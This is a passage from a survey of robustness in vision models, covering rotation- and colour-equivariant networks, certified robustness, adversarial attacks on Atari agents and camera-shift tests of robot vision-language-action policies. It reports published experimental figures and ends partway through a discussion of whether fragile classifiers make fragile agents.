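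The same happens across a whole layer. A quarter turn of the picture turns the four feature maps and moves each into the next one's place. Filters in later layers span all four maps, so the program turns each filter and reorders its parts to match. After the last convolution, the network keeps only the largest value over the four orientations. The label therefore stays the same under quarter turns, because this step discards orientation much as the averaging by Alabau-Bosque and colleagues discards position. If a network outlines regions instead of labelling the whole picture, its output has to turn with the input. *Rotation Equivariant CNNs for Digital Pathology* (2018) describes a final layer for each purpose.

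The design guarantees nothing at other angles. If the edge in the patch lies at 45 degrees, one corner is white, the opposite corner is black and the other two are grey (0.5). The four versions then give 1, 1, −1 and −1, so the largest value drops from 2 to 1. The network has to learn from its training pictures that this is still the same edge.

Cohen and Welling tested the design on 50,000 handwritten digits rotated by random angles. Its error rate was 2.28%, compared with 5.03% for an ordinary convolutional network with about the same number of weights. The structure helped even though both networks had been trained on rotated digits. A version that pooled over the orientations after every layer had an error rate of 3.21%. Once a layer has discarded the direction of each stroke, later layers can't detect whether the strokes meet at the right angle.

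The design also helped on CIFAR-10, where most objects are upright. Without data augmentation, a version that also used mirror images cut a ResNet's error from 9.45% to 6.46%. *Exploiting Learned Symmetries in Group Equivariant Convolutions* (2021) could not reproduce these figures but found a larger gain, from 13.10% to 8.06%.

Subsampling can break the guarantee even for quarter turns. A layer that keeps every second value in a row of five keeps the first, third and fifth, and reversing the row leaves it with the same three values. In a row of four it keeps the first and third, but if the row is reversed it keeps the original fourth and second. *Using and Abusing Equivariance* (2023) compared exactly and approximately equivariant networks on handwritten digits. When trained only on upright digits, the exact network did significantly better on rotated ones. In a second experiment, the training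 data included some rotations. The exact network became almost invariant to rotation in general, while the accuracy of the others fell markedly on angles missing from the training data.

Neither property helps much against an attacker who can choose a modest rotation. Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml tested an equivariant CIFAR-10 network of Cohen and Welling's type on the grid of 775 rotations and shifts in *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (2019). It scored 93.4% on unaltered pictures and 16.9% on the grid, compared with 92.1% and 9.5% for an ordinary network. Adding random rotations to the training raised the grid scores to 71.6% for the equivariant network and 58.3% for the ordinary one. The equivariant network was also deeper, with 44 layers instead of 32, so its equivariance may not account for the whole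 difference.

### Filters around the hue circle

Lengyel, Strafforello and colleagues (2023) applied the same idea to colour in *Color Equivariant Convolutional Networks*. When colours are plotted on red, green and blue axes, greys lie along the diagonal, and rotating a colour around it changes the hue. The researchers rotated the colour weights of each first-layer filter by 0, 120 and 240 degrees. A filter for red petals thus also provides filters for green and blue ones, and the network still records which version responded.

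They trained ResNets on several image datasets, including Flowers-102, which has 102 kinds of flower. The table shows percentage accuracy on the original test images and average percentage accuracy over hue shifts all the way around the colour circle. The colour-equivariant networks used the turned filters only in their first two stages. "Jitter" means training on randomly recoloured copies.

| Network | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, shifted | Flowers | Flowers, shifted | ImageNet | ImageNet, shifted |
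|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.7 | 85.3 | 66.8 | 13.4 | 69.7 | 54.7 |
| Colour-equivariant | 93.9 | 91.4 | 68.4 | 33.3 | 70.0 | 62.3 |
| Ordinary, jitter | 93.0 | 92.9 | 68.8 | 68.4 | 69.4 | 67.1 |
| Colour-equivariant, jitter | 93.9 | 93.8 | 71.7 | 71.4 | 69.4 | 68.7 |

The hue-rotated filters halved the accuracy lost to hue shifts on ImageNet without lowering accuracy on unshifted images. Augmentation alone did better on every shifted set, and combining the two worked best. On the flower images, a version with hue-rotated filters only in its first stage had accuracy peaks at shifts of −120, 0 and 120 degrees, the angles built into those filters.

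Rotating a colour's hue by 120 degrees only swaps the colour channels, but other angles can cause errors. Pure red, (1, 0, 0), rotated by 60 degrees becomes (0.67, 0.67, −0.33), and a pixel can't contain a negative amount of blue. If the program replaces −0.33 with 0 and rotates the colour back, the result is (0.89, 0.22, 0.22), a paler red than the original.

In *Learning Color Equivariant Representations*, Yang, O'Mahony and Allen-Blanchette (2024) avoided this by shifting the hue of the picture instead of the filter. Their network receives several copies of the picture, each with its hue moved further around the colour circle. With four hues, its equivariance was more than a thousand times as precise as in Lengyel and colleagues' version. On coloured digits whose hues were missing from the training data, an ordinary network misread 57.4%, Lengyel and colleagues' network 3.1% and the new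 one 2.1%. With three hues, both equivariant networks misread 1.8%, so the extra precision made little difference to accuracy.

Saturation and lightness are harder to handle because they have end points. If a program adds 0.5 to a saturation of 0.8 and cuts the result off at 1, subtracting 0.5 again gives 0.5, and the original value is lost. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *A Hypertoroidal Covering for Perfect Color Equivariance*, bent the scale into a circle:

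s = ½ + ½ sin θ

Starting from a saturation of 0.5, quarter steps around this circle lead to 1, 0.5, 0 and back to 0.5. No step takes a value outside the saturation range, so every step is reversible. The average equivariance error for saturation fell from 0.445 to less than 0.00001.

This equivariance is exact only for steps around the circle, and dimming the light isn't such a step. A quarter step brightens medium values and darkens the brightest ones, whereas dimming darkens everything. On photographs taken in lower light than the training pictures, the new network's error was 13.1%, compared with 6.6% in the usual light. That was still far below the 37.7% of an ordinary network and the 34.8% of the 2024 design.

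Making a network equivariant to more kinds of colour change doesn't always make it more accurate. Yang, Xu and colleagues also tested networks on tissue images from a hospital that had supplied no training data. An ordinary ResNet-50 misclassified 28.9% of these images, a network equivariant to saturation 12.1%, and one equivariant to hue, saturation and lightness 20.0%. Saturation varied most unevenly across the images. All the networks had about the same number of weights, so each additional symmetry left fewer filters for other features. The researchers add that colour equivariance takes more computation and can lower accuracy when colours barely shift.

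### Penalising inconsistent answers

Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml kept an ordinary network and changed what its training rewards. For each training picture x with label y, the program makes a rotated and shifted copy x′ and minimises

L(f(x′), y) + λ · D(f(x′), f(x))

L is the usual loss on the copy, D measures how much the two sets of class probabilities differ, and λ sets the weight of this penalty. For D they used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum over all classes of p′ · log(p′/p), where p′ is the probability for the copy and p the one for the original. Suppose a network gives "cat" 90% and "dog" 10% on the upright picture, but 60% and 40% on the tilted one. It labels both pictures "cat", but the penalty is still 0.31, so training corrects the disagreement before it becomes an error.

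The table shows results on CIFAR-10 in per cent. The copy is either random or the worst of ten random ones.

| Training copies | Penalty | Unaltered | Worst of 775 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | No | 89.9 | 58.3 |
| Random | Yes | 89.5 | 73.2 |
| Worst of ten | No | 91.8 | 71.2 |
| Worst of ten | Yes | 90.4 | 77.5 |

With random copies, the penalty added 15 points, and an ordinary network slightly outperformed the equivariant one trained on rotations. It also beat worst-of-ten training without the penalty, in a fraction of the computing time. These gains may be slightly inflated because the researchers chose λ using the test pictures, though a wide range of values worked.

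Following the gradient helped in training, although it is a poor way to find harmful rotations when testing a network. With a penalty based on squared differences, replacing ten random tries with five gradient steps raised accuracy on the grid from 75.9% to 77.8%.

The researchers also proved that improving worst-case accuracy doesn't have to lower ordinary accuracy. If every allowed copy of a picture has the same correct label, then with unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the classifier with the lowest worst-case loss also has the lowest ordinary loss. Photographs of house numbers keep the same label when tilted slightly. On these, adding the penalty to random augmentation raised accuracy from 94.0% to 96.2% on unaltered pictures and from 82.6% to 90.9% on the grid. On CIFAR-10, the penalty slightly lowered ordinary accuracy, so the guarantee for unlimited data doesn't necessarily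 hold with 50,000 training pictures.

### Proving a label for every angle

A search over 31 angles can miss a harmful one in between. A certificate is a proof that covers every angle in a range.

The simplest proofs use intervals. The program works out the lowest and highest value each pixel can take as the picture turns through a range of angles, then calculates the resulting bounds for every value in the network. A weighted sum is lowest when the inputs with positive weights are at their minimum and those with negative weights are at their maximum. If the lowest possible score for the correct class is still above the highest possible score for every other class, no angle in the range changes the label.

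Intervals are usually too loose because they bound each pixel separately. Suppose one pixel fades from 1 to 0 as the picture turns, while its neighbour brightens from 0 to 1, so their values always sum to 1. The intervals allow any sum from 0 to 2, so the proof also has to cover pictures that no rotation could produce.

Balunović, Baader and colleagues (2019), in *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks*, replaced each interval with two sloping lines, a lower and an upper limit that change with the angle. Their program, DeepG, finds the lower line for a pixel like this:

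1. Calculate the pixel's value at a sample of angles and fit a line just below these values.
2. Calculate the most by which the true value could fall below the line at any other angle.
3. Lower the line by that amount.

For one pixel of a digit rotated by up to 45 degrees, the line fitted to the pixel's value was 1.07 − 0.90φ, where φ is the angle in radians. The true value could fall at most 0.10 below this line, so 0.97 − 0.90φ is a guaranteed lower bound. The lines for all pixels depend on the same φ, so the proof accounts for which pixel values can occur together.

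DeepG proved that the network would keep the correct label for 87.8% of MNIST digits under rotations of up to 30 degrees either way, compared with 7.1% for intervals. On CIFAR-10, with rotations of up to 10 degrees, the figures were 87.8% and 28.4%. These percentages come from samples of 100 pictures and count only those that the network labelled correctly before rotation. The CIFAR-10 network had an accuracy of 71.2% without rotation, so its certified accuracy over all pictures was about 62.5%. An attack found angles that caused errors for 10.8% of the correctly labelled pictures, which left 1.4% undecided.

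Combined changes are harder to certify. When Balunović and colleagues allowed MNIST digits to change slightly in size, angle, contrast and brightness at once, DeepG proved that 34.0% of the digits would keep their labels, although an attack found no errors.

*TSS* (Li, Rimanic and colleagues, 2020) uses randomised smoothing, which certifies a vote over many randomly transformed copies of a picture instead of a single run of the network.

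Suppose the program changes the brightness by a random amount of up to 50 points either way, and the network answers "dog" for 90% of these amounts and "cat" for the rest. An attacker who brightens the picture by 20 points moves the range by 20. The old and new ranges share 80% of their length, so the attacker can change at most 20% of the answers, and "dog" keeps at least 70%. No brightness change of less than 40 points can overturn the result, as long as no pixel reaches pure black or white.

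The argument works because two brightness changes combine into a single brightness change. Rotations don't combine this way because each one blends pixels again, so turning a picture by 10 degrees and then by 20 blurs it more than turning it once by 30. Li and colleagues therefore sample closely spaced angles, calculate how much the picture can differ between them, and use smoothing to protect against differences of that size.

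On CIFAR-10, this method certified 70.6% of all pictures for rotations of up to 10 degrees, compared with 62.5% for DeepG. On ImageNet, it certified 70.0% for brightness changes of up to 40% and 30.4% for rotations of up to 30 degrees. In tests by Engstrom and colleagues, an ordinary ResNet-50 was 45.0% accurate at the worst angle they tried. Proved figures are usually lower than tested ones because every undecided picture counts as a failure.

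Verifiers can also check hue shifts. *Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against A Family of Semantic Perturbations* (2019) adds a layer in front of the network that converts a change in hue, saturation, lightness or angle into pixel values. An existing verifier can then treat the change as the input and check a range of values. *Precise and Generalized Robustness Certification for Neural Networks* (2023) extends certification to changes such as weather and artistic style by using an image generator to define them. Such a proof covers the weather effects the generator produces, which may differ from real weather.

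Every certificate applies to one picture and one mathematical description of the change, so a proof for digital rotation doesn't cover what happens when a camera moves to one side and captures another face of the object. A smoothing certificate covers only the vote over many runs of the network, and an engineer who runs it once to save time loses the guarantee. The guarantee also has a small chance of being wrong because the program estimates the vote from a sample.

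### When the answer should change

A certificate also can't show that the label should stay the same. Lengyel and colleagues point out that primates may have evolved colour vision to find ripe fruit among green leaves. Shifting the hue by a third of the colour circle turns a red traffic light green, so a network that is invariant to hue has to rely on the lamp's position.

They measured how much accuracy a network loses by discarding colour, using red, green and blue digits. The network had to name both the digit and its colour, and some of the 30 combinations were rare in the training data. The colour-equivariant network scored 91.4% and an ordinary one 71.6%. A version of the colour-equivariant network that discarded hue at the end scored 29.4%, and a network that received greyscale pictures scored 24.2%. A network without colour information could score only about 33% even if it read every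 digit correctly, because it would have to guess among three colours.

In another test, each digit's hue varied randomly around a typical value. The equivariant network did better while hue helped identify the digit, but the invariant one overtook it once the standard deviation of the hue reached about 48 degrees. Colour matters little for many ordinary photographs. Yang, O'Mahony and Allen-Blanchette found that training a ResNet on greyscale images raised its error on CIFAR-10 only from 7.9% to 8.5%.

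Rotation has a similar limit, because half a turn makes a 6 look like a 9. A network that pools over four orientations must give an upside-down 6 the same label as an upright one. Yet Cohen and Welling's network misclassified only 2.28% of rotated digits. Since 6s and 9s make up a fifth of all digits, a network that couldn't distinguish them would get about half of them wrong and have an overall error near 10%. Handwritten digits must therefore contain other clues, such as a straighter stem on the 9. Printed digits may lack these clues, so a system that reads meters would do better with a network that tolerates only small tilts.

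Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues described the general problem in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018). An excessively invariant network gives the same answer even when a change to the image changes the right answer, which is the reverse of an ordinary adversarial example. They found that they could alter the class-defining content of almost any MNIST or ImageNet picture without changing the network's internal features.

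Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, showed that defences can make a network more likely to keep its original label when a picture has changed enough to need a new one. They altered pictures within the limits that certified networks provably tolerated, and people then gave the pictures a different label. In those cases the certificate guaranteed that the network would keep the original label, which was now wrong. Widening the certified range therefore helps only if people would still give the original label to every picture within it.

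Tolerance of rotation may also reduce resistance to faint noise. In *Can we have it all?*, Kamath, Deshpande and colleagues (2021) trained networks on increasingly large rotations and found that they became easier to fool with noise. Training against stronger noise made networks less tolerant of rotations and shifts. Engstrom and colleagues' results for noise training fit this on MNIST but not on CIFAR-10. The conflict may also depend on the training schedule, since Kamath and colleagues improved both kinds of robustness together by starting with small changes of each kind and gradually increasing them.

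## Experiments on game-playing agents and robots

Unlike a classifier's mistake, an agent's mistake affects the next image it receives. In Atari video games, a common test for agents, the policy (the function that chooses an action from what the agent observes) is often a convolutional network. It receives the last four screens, shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels in greyscale, and scores each possible action, such as left or right. The agent takes the action with the highest score, and the result appears on the next screen. In Breakout, where a paddle has to keep a ball in play, a move in the wrong direction leaves the paddle further from where the ball will land. The agent loses a life if the ball is about to land, but has time to correct the mistake if the ball is still far away.

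Researchers train these policies by reinforcement learning, in which the program plays many games and adjusts the network's weights to collect more reward. In *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, Korkmaz (2023) credits Huang and colleagues and Kos and Song with the first attacks on such policies, in 2017. Both groups adapted the fast gradient sign method to agents, so their attacks needed the policy's weights and could alter every pixel of every screen.

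### One pixel in a few frames

In *Minimalistic Attacks*, Qu, Sun and colleagues (2019) studied how much more limited an attack could be and still succeed. Their attacker sees only the policy's action probabilities, changes between one and ten pixels, and leaves most frames unaltered if possible. They tested it on Pong, Breakout, Space Invaders, Seaquest, Qbert and BeamRider.

For each game, Qu and colleagues attacked agents trained by four methods, all with the same network design. One method, DQN, estimates how much reward each action will eventually bring. The other three, PPO2, A2C and ACKTR, learn action probabilities directly and differ mainly in how they calculate each update. The researchers turned DQN's estimates into probabilities with a softmax so that the same attack worked on all four.

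The attacker's real goal is to lower the total reward over a whole game, which is hard to search for one frame at a time. Qu and colleagues replaced it with a simpler goal, changing the agent's action in the current frame. If o is the action the agent would have taken, s the input, δ the edit and π the action probabilities, the attacker maximises

D = max_{j≠o} π(s + δ)ⱼ − π(s + δ)ₒ

Suppose the agent gives "left" a probability of 60%, "right" 30% and "stay" 10%, so D is −0.3. If an edit changes these to 42%, 48% and 10%, D rises to 0.06 and the agent goes right. Whenever D is positive, the edit has changed the agent's action.

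The search is a genetic algorithm with ten candidate edits, each consisting of a position and a change in brightness. In every round it keeps the best two, creates new candidates by recombining old ones and adding small random changes, and tests them on the policy. It stops when D becomes positive or after 400 tries. A greyscale screen allows about 1.8 million one-pixel edits, so the search tries at most one in 4,500 of them.

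To choose the frames, Qu and colleagues measured how undecided the policy was:

ζ = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ / log m

Here pᵢ is the probability of action i and m is the number of actions. If all actions are equally likely, ζ is 1. If one of four actions has 97% and the others 1% each, ζ is about 0.12. The attacker edits a frame only when ζ is below a chosen threshold, meaning the agent is confident. In Pong, the agent was most confident when the ball was close to its paddle, which is when a wrong move loses the agent a point. This is a reason to attack confident moments, even though an undecided agent should be easier to sway.

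In Breakout, with the threshold set at the average ζ, changing one pixel in each selected frame cut the rewards of all four agents by more than half. Other games usually required a few more pixels, but four were enough to defeat most of the agents almost completely. In Qbert, changing two pixels reduced the DQN agent's score from 10,000 to zero. Agents that scored higher without an attack were not always more resistant. In Space Invaders, A2C started ahead of DQN but lost points faster as more pixels were changed.

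Qu and colleagues then lowered the threshold in Breakout so that the attacker changed fewer frames. Editing one pixel in an average of six frames out of about 535 cut the DQN agent's reward from 224 to 13.7. Attacking 27 frames also removed much of the PPO2 agent's reward. A Breakout game ends after five missed balls, so six edits are little more than one per life. The attack works both because one badly timed move can lose a life and because the network is sensitive to single pixels.

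These results come from deliberate attacks. Qu and colleagues did not test dots at random positions or moments, and random dots rarely changed the labels of photographs in the experiments by Vargas and Su. The attacker also has to intercept each shrunken screen, find a harmful pixel and insert it directly into the agent's input before the agent acts. The search was much faster when it started from the edit that worked on the previous attacked frame, and sometimes that edit worked again without any search. Qu and colleagues worry most about uses such as medical treatment, where time passes between taking an image and acting on it.

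### Tilted and shifted game screens

Korkmaz tested changes that need no search during the game and no access to the policy. Every screen in a game gets the same small change: a tilt, a shift by a pixel or two, a slight change of perspective, or a change in brightness and contrast. Korkmaz used agents trained with an improved version of DQN and measured the damage as

loss = (normal score − score with the change) / (normal score − lowest possible score)

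The table shows this loss as a percentage, averaged over ten games. The last column is for noise computed with Carlini and Wagner's method, which searches for the smallest change that makes the agent choose a different action.

| Game | Tilt | Loss from tilt | Shift (pixels) | Loss from shift | Loss from perspective | Loss from brightness and contrast | Loss from computed noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
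| Bank Heist | 1.4° | 99.7 | 1 and 1 | 98.5 | 99.8 | 96.6 | 98.2 |
| James Bond | 1.6° | 63.5 | 0 and 1 | 86.5 | 86.5 | 91.3 | 45.1 |
| Pong | 3° | 99.0 | 2 and 1 | 100 | 99.6 | 100 | 99.5 |
| Riverraid | 1.8° | 94.2 | 1 and 2 | 93.5 | 96.8 | 95.1 | 92.8 |
| Time Pilot | 5° | 58.1 | 2 and 2 | 62.3 | 62.4 | 66.3 | 56.7 |

A tilt of 1.4 degrees left the Bank Heist agent with an average of 2 points. These simple changes did about as much damage as noise computed for the particular policy, and in James Bond they appear to have done more. The figures for James Bond and Time Pilot have standard errors of up to 24 points, so the ranking of the changes within those games is unreliable. The loss from tilting in Time Pilot also doesn't match the reported score of 3,150, which would imply a loss of about 67%.

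Training on game screens probably makes this weakness worse. Photographs vary in framing and angle, but an Atari game always draws its walls and score in the same place, so an agent trained on unaltered screens is never trained on tilted ones.

Korkmaz describes all these changes as visually imperceptible. This is plausible for the tilts and shifts, which were closer to the original image than the computed noise was in every game, as measured by a distance based on network features. It is less plausible for some of the contrast changes. In Riverraid, Korkmaz multiplied each pixel value by 2.4 and subtracted 275, which turns every pixel below about 115 black on a scale from 0 to 255.

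Korkmaz also tested policies trained by two methods designed to withstand worst-case noise. SA-DDQN adds a penalty during training whenever noise within a set limit could make another action look better than the agent's current choice. RADIAL calculates upper and lower bounds on the value of each action under such noise, much as interval certificates do for classifiers. Korkmaz concludes that policies trained by either method are less robust to natural changes than policies trained the ordinary way.

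The evidence that adversarial training makes agents more fragile is mixed. At the strengths used in the table, tilts and shifts ruined the scores of all three kinds of agent in Bank Heist and Pong, so the agents could not be compared on those changes. Under blur, the adversarially trained agents mostly did better. In Bank Heist, SA-DDQN lost 0.3% of its score, while the ordinary agent lost 98.3%. Korkmaz's conclusion rests on a second experiment, which varied the strength of each change. Raising the brightness by between 3.1 and 20 steps made an adversarially trained policy's performance collapse but barely affected the ordinary one. The adversarially trained policies also did worse over a wide range of contrast changes, tilts and compression artefacts. Adversarial training can therefore make an agent much more fragile under mild changes, though not under every kind. Classifiers showed a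 similar pattern when Kihara and colleagues shifted the hue of photographs.

In a follow-up, *Understanding and Diagnosing Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Korkmaz (2024) looked for the directions in which a small change to the screen most favours a different action, then for the direction that many screens in a game share. Policies trained for robustness still had such directions, though these differed from those of ordinary policies and fluctuated more over time. This supports the earlier result, but it isn't independent confirmation because the same researcher did both studies.

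### Robot arms and moved cameras

Since 2025, much of the testing has moved to robots controlled by vision-language-action models. These models take camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the bowl on the plate", and output movements for a robot arm. Many researchers test them on LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks that the best open models complete more than 95% of the time.

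Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) repeated these tasks in *LIBERO-Plus*, changing one thing at a time. For the camera tests, they moved the fixed camera that watches the scene up to twice as far away, swung it around the scene by up to 75 degrees, or turned it by 2 to 10 degrees. For the lighting tests, they changed the light's colour, direction, highlights and shadows. For the background tests, they replaced the textures of the room and tabletop. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed by eight of their ten policies.

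| Policy | Vision encoder | Unaltered | Camera | Lighting | Background |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | SigLIP and DINOv2 | 76.5 | 1.1 | 4.4 | 25.3 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | SigLIP and DINOv2 | 97.1 | 59.7 | 85.8 | 92.4 |
| OpenVLA-OFT without wrist camera | SigLIP and DINOv2 | 95.3 | 16.8 | 68.2 | 92.5 |
| UniVLA | SigLIP and DINOv2 | 95.2 | 4.3 | 59.1 | 80.0 |
| π0 | PaliGemma | 94.2 | 15.8 | 79.6 | 78.5 |
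| π0-fast | PaliGemma | 85.5 | 66.4 | 73.0 | 67.7 |
| NORA | Qwen-2.5-VL | 87.9 | 4.0 | 31.0 | 50.5 |
| WorldVLA | VQ-GAN | 79.1 | 0.3 | 29.4 | 14.5 |

Only WorldVLA's encoder is largely convolutional. The others are vision transformers, and most of the policies that use them also failed badly when the camera moved. The choice of encoder can't explain the differences, because policies with the same pair of encoders completed between 1.1% and 59.7% of the tasks after camera changes. π0 and π0-fast also share an encoder but represent the arm's movements differently, and their results are 50 points apart.

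A second camera on the robot's wrist helps policies cope with changes to the scene camera. In tests that moved the scene camera but left the wrist view normal, OpenVLA-OFT's success rate was 59.7% with the wrist camera and 16.8% without it. When Fei and colleagues replaced the scene camera's picture with a black frame, three policies still completed between 43% and 67% of the tasks from the wrist view. *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) treats the wrist view as a shortcut and blanks it out in training and testing to measure how well a policy copes when it has only the moved scene camera.

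Fei and colleagues tested OpenVLA-OFT with pairs of changes and consistently found fewer successes than they would expect if the two changes acted independently. For example, if one change preserved 80% of successes and another preserved 50%, together they would preserve 40% if they were independent. Engstrom and colleagues had found a similar effect in classifiers when rotating and shifting images.

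Newer policies handle lighting changes much better but still have trouble with camera changes. In *IndustrialVLA-Bench*, Wang, Rao and colleagues (2026) ran six recent open policies three times each on the *LIBERO-Plus* tests. The figures are percentages of tasks completed.

| Policy | Unaltered | Camera | Lighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos Policy | 97.6 | 72.7 | 98.5 |
| π0.5 | 96.5 | 70.6 | 96.8 |
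| GR00T-N1.7 | 97.9 | 64.4 | 94.9 |
| UnifoLM-VLA-0 | 97.9 | 57.0 | 93.7 |
| FastWAM | 96.6 | 44.7 | 94.2 |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-0 | 98.1 | 40.2 | 94.5 |

The policy with the highest score on unaltered tasks had the lowest score when the camera moved. Wang and colleagues suggest that the visual encoder filters out most changes in lighting, while moving the camera changes how positions in the image correspond to where the arm has to go. If a cup appears 20 pixels further left because the camera has turned, a policy that learned to link image positions to arm movements will reach for the wrong place, even if it recognises the cup.

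*LIBERO-Plus* combines changes in the colour of the light with changes in its direction and shadows, so its lighting scores don't measure the effect of colour alone. *Colosseum V2* (2026) includes separate tests for the colour of objects, the table, the background and the light.

Robots can also face several kinds of fault at once. In *LIBERO-MOR* (2026), a mixture of faults cut the success rates of seven policies from 79–97% to 40–63%. The mixture included delayed arm movements as well as visual changes, so the visual changes account for only part of the loss.

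### How small a camera movement matters

The camera changes in *LIBERO-Plus* are often large enough that a person would need a second look. In *LIBERO-RIG*, Cui, Wang and colleagues (2026) started with much smaller changes, like those from bumping a camera. They rotated the scene camera in place by 2, 5, 10, 15 or 25 degrees, dividing the angle between tilting up or down, turning sideways and rolling. Each policy made 500 attempts at every angle on each set of tasks.

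On tasks that test the handling of different objects, a twist of 2 degrees lowered π0.5's success rate only from 98.8% to 98.0%. NORA, which doesn't use the wrist camera, dropped from 91.8% to 53.2%, and X-VLA dropped from 97.8% to 74.6%. Over all the tasks, π0.5 kept a success rate of at least 80% for twists of up to 15 degrees, OpenVLA-OFT for twists of up to 5 degrees, and X-VLA for twists of up to 2 degrees. No policy tested on all the tasks reached 80% at 25 degrees.

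Twisting the camera may put objects out of view. Cui and colleagues checked frame by frame and found that an object needed for the task never came into view in about 5% of the episodes with a changed scene camera. This can't explain the larger failures. When they moved the camera 35 degrees around the table, OpenVLA-OFT's success rate on one set of tasks fell to 23%, although every necessary object was visible.

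By contrast, Li, Eret and colleagues (2026), in *RoboPRO*, found no drop in average success under visual changes that included shifted pictures. They trained π0, π0.5 and X-VLA on 16,000 demonstrations of household tasks, half of them in cluttered scenes. They then simulated camera vibration by moving each frame by a random amount of up to 5 pixels, and also tested blur and changes in lighting. Averaged over all the visual changes, success went from 50% to 53% for π0, from 65% to 69% for π0.5 and from 41% to 44% for X-VLA.

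The random shifts alone raised π0.5's success by 5 points. Li and colleagues attribute this partly to chance and suggest that the shifts may also make the policy realign the arm more often. Objects in the arm's way lowered success by 9 to 13 points, and rewording the instruction lowered it by 6 to 8.

The two studies are less contradictory than they look. In an image 224 pixels high, the 2-degree twist would move the scene roughly 5 pixels sideways and 5 vertically, about as far as the largest random shifts. But a twisted camera displaces every frame in the same direction, so the arm could miss in the same direction each time, whereas random shifts change from frame to frame and their effects may largely cancel out. The studies also used different simulators and training data, so only a test of both changes on the same policy could confirm this explanation.

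### Training on varied scenes

Fei and colleagues tried to close the gap with more varied training. They replayed successful demonstrations in scenes with new camera positions, lighting, textures, extra objects and image noise, and kept more than 20,000 that still succeeded. They then trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT further on these demonstrations. Its success rate rose from 55.6% to 92.8% under camera changes and from 92.7% to 94.9% under lighting changes.

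The policy was trained on camera angles that differed from the test angles by only 5 degrees. The result is useful to an engineer who knows roughly where the cameras will be, but it doesn't show that the policy works from any angle.

Other researchers have changed the policy's design. *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026) describes a policy that expresses movements relative to a local frame chosen from what it observes, instead of in fixed room coordinates. The paper reports 69.7% success under camera changes and 98.3% under lighting changes. *ΔWAM* (2026) describes a policy that also learns to predict how the scene will change. It completed 98.2% of unaltered tasks, but only 60.9% after camera changes and 86.8% after lighting changes. Under camera changes, neither policy reached the 92.8% that Fei and colleagues achieved with varied training.

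The choice of vision encoder can also affect how well a robot copes with changes in lighting. *Contrastive Action-Image Pre-training for Visuomotor Control* (2026) compares policies trained on demonstrations in normal light and tested in other conditions, including dimmer light. An encoder trained to match images with robot actions gave the highest success rate in every condition. The encoder from Qwen3.5, a general vision-language model, sometimes kept a larger share of its original performance, but that performance was much lower to begin with.

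Cui and colleagues tested the further-trained policy from *LIBERO-Plus* on their own camera changes. When they twisted the scene camera, the policy completed an average of 86.7% of tasks across all five angles, compared with 70.1% for the ordinary OpenVLA-OFT. When they moved the scene camera to a new position, the further-trained policy completed 78.7% and the ordinary one 59.0%. The extra training had not included changes to the wrist camera, and when they twisted and slid that camera, the further-trained policy completed 72.3% of tasks and the ordinary one 73.0%.

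## Does a fragile classifier make a fragile agent?

A wrong label does no harm until something acts on it. The argument from a fragile classifier to a fragile agent needs four premises:

1. The vision module makes errors under some small change to the image.
2. Such changes occur where the agent works, or someone can impose them there.
3. Nothing later in the system corrects the error.
4. The error alters an action that matters.

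If one premise fails, the agent may cope well with a poor classifier, but it can still be fragile for other reasons, even when its perception is perfect. In *Observed Adversaries in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Lim and Soh (2022) trained simulated robots to carry two boxes to a cart while a simulated person moved about nearby. The robots received everyone's exact position, so they had no vision module to fool. They earned close to the maximum reward when the person moved at random. Lim and Soh then trained the person to hinder the robots without touching them, and some robots froze when the person loitered near the edge of the map. Robots trained beside a person who wandered more widely didn't have this problem.

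### Errors in the vision module

Experiments on standard photographs support the first premise for many networks. But the premise may not hold for an agent that has a newer encoder trained on far more pictures, or one that sees only a few kinds of object under fixed lights.

Newer encoders still make errors, though not always the same ones. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 vision-language models on images that mislead models without any added faint noise. One set contains 1,000 photographs of objects with a misleading word attached. Another contains unaltered photographs that ResNet-50 networks got wrong but people label with about 90% accuracy. Versions of CLIP trained to resist faint noise labelled 31.6% of the first set and 34.2% of the second correctly, worse than ordinary CLIP. SigLIP2, a newer encoder, did best overall. Both sets are deliberately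 hard, so these figures don't measure everyday error rates.

The first premise is also easy to satisfy because it requires only that some harmful change exist. Gilmer and colleagues describe a "test set attack", in which the attacker alters nothing and hopes for a picture that the classifier gets wrong. Every classifier that makes errors is open to this attack. The first premise therefore holds for almost every vision module, and the argument depends mainly on the other three.

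### How easily the world produces each change

The table ranks the changes from the most to the least common in ordinary use.

| Change | Ordinary cause | What an attacker needs |
|---|---|---|
| One-pixel shift | Any slight movement of the camera or object | A nudge |
| Tilt of a few degrees | A bumped camera, a slope, an object lying askew | Access to the camera or the object |
| Coloured light | Sunset, street lamps, illuminated signs | A lamp |
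| One random pixel changed | A faulty sensor pixel | Access to the sensor or image data |
| Large hue shift of the whole image | Software that mixes up the colour channels | Access to the software or image data |
| One chosen pixel changed | Almost none | Access to the image data and usually many runs of the network |

Coloured light changes an image differently from a hue shift. Suppose a lamp gives off 80% as much green as red, and half as much blue as red. A surface that looks grey in white light, with RGB values (150, 150, 150), becomes (150, 120, 75), a dull orange. A hue shift would leave the grey unchanged. Accuracy under hue shifts is therefore only a rough guide to accuracy under coloured lamps.

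Gilmer and colleagues' main objection to the second premise is that researchers often study attacks that a real attacker would have no reason to use. For instance, someone who wants to avoid being identified by traffic cameras could design a licence plate that a network misreads, but this would fail if a person reviewed the photograph and could still read the plate. Coating the plate with a clear spray that overexposes the photograph would stop both the network and the reviewer from reading it.

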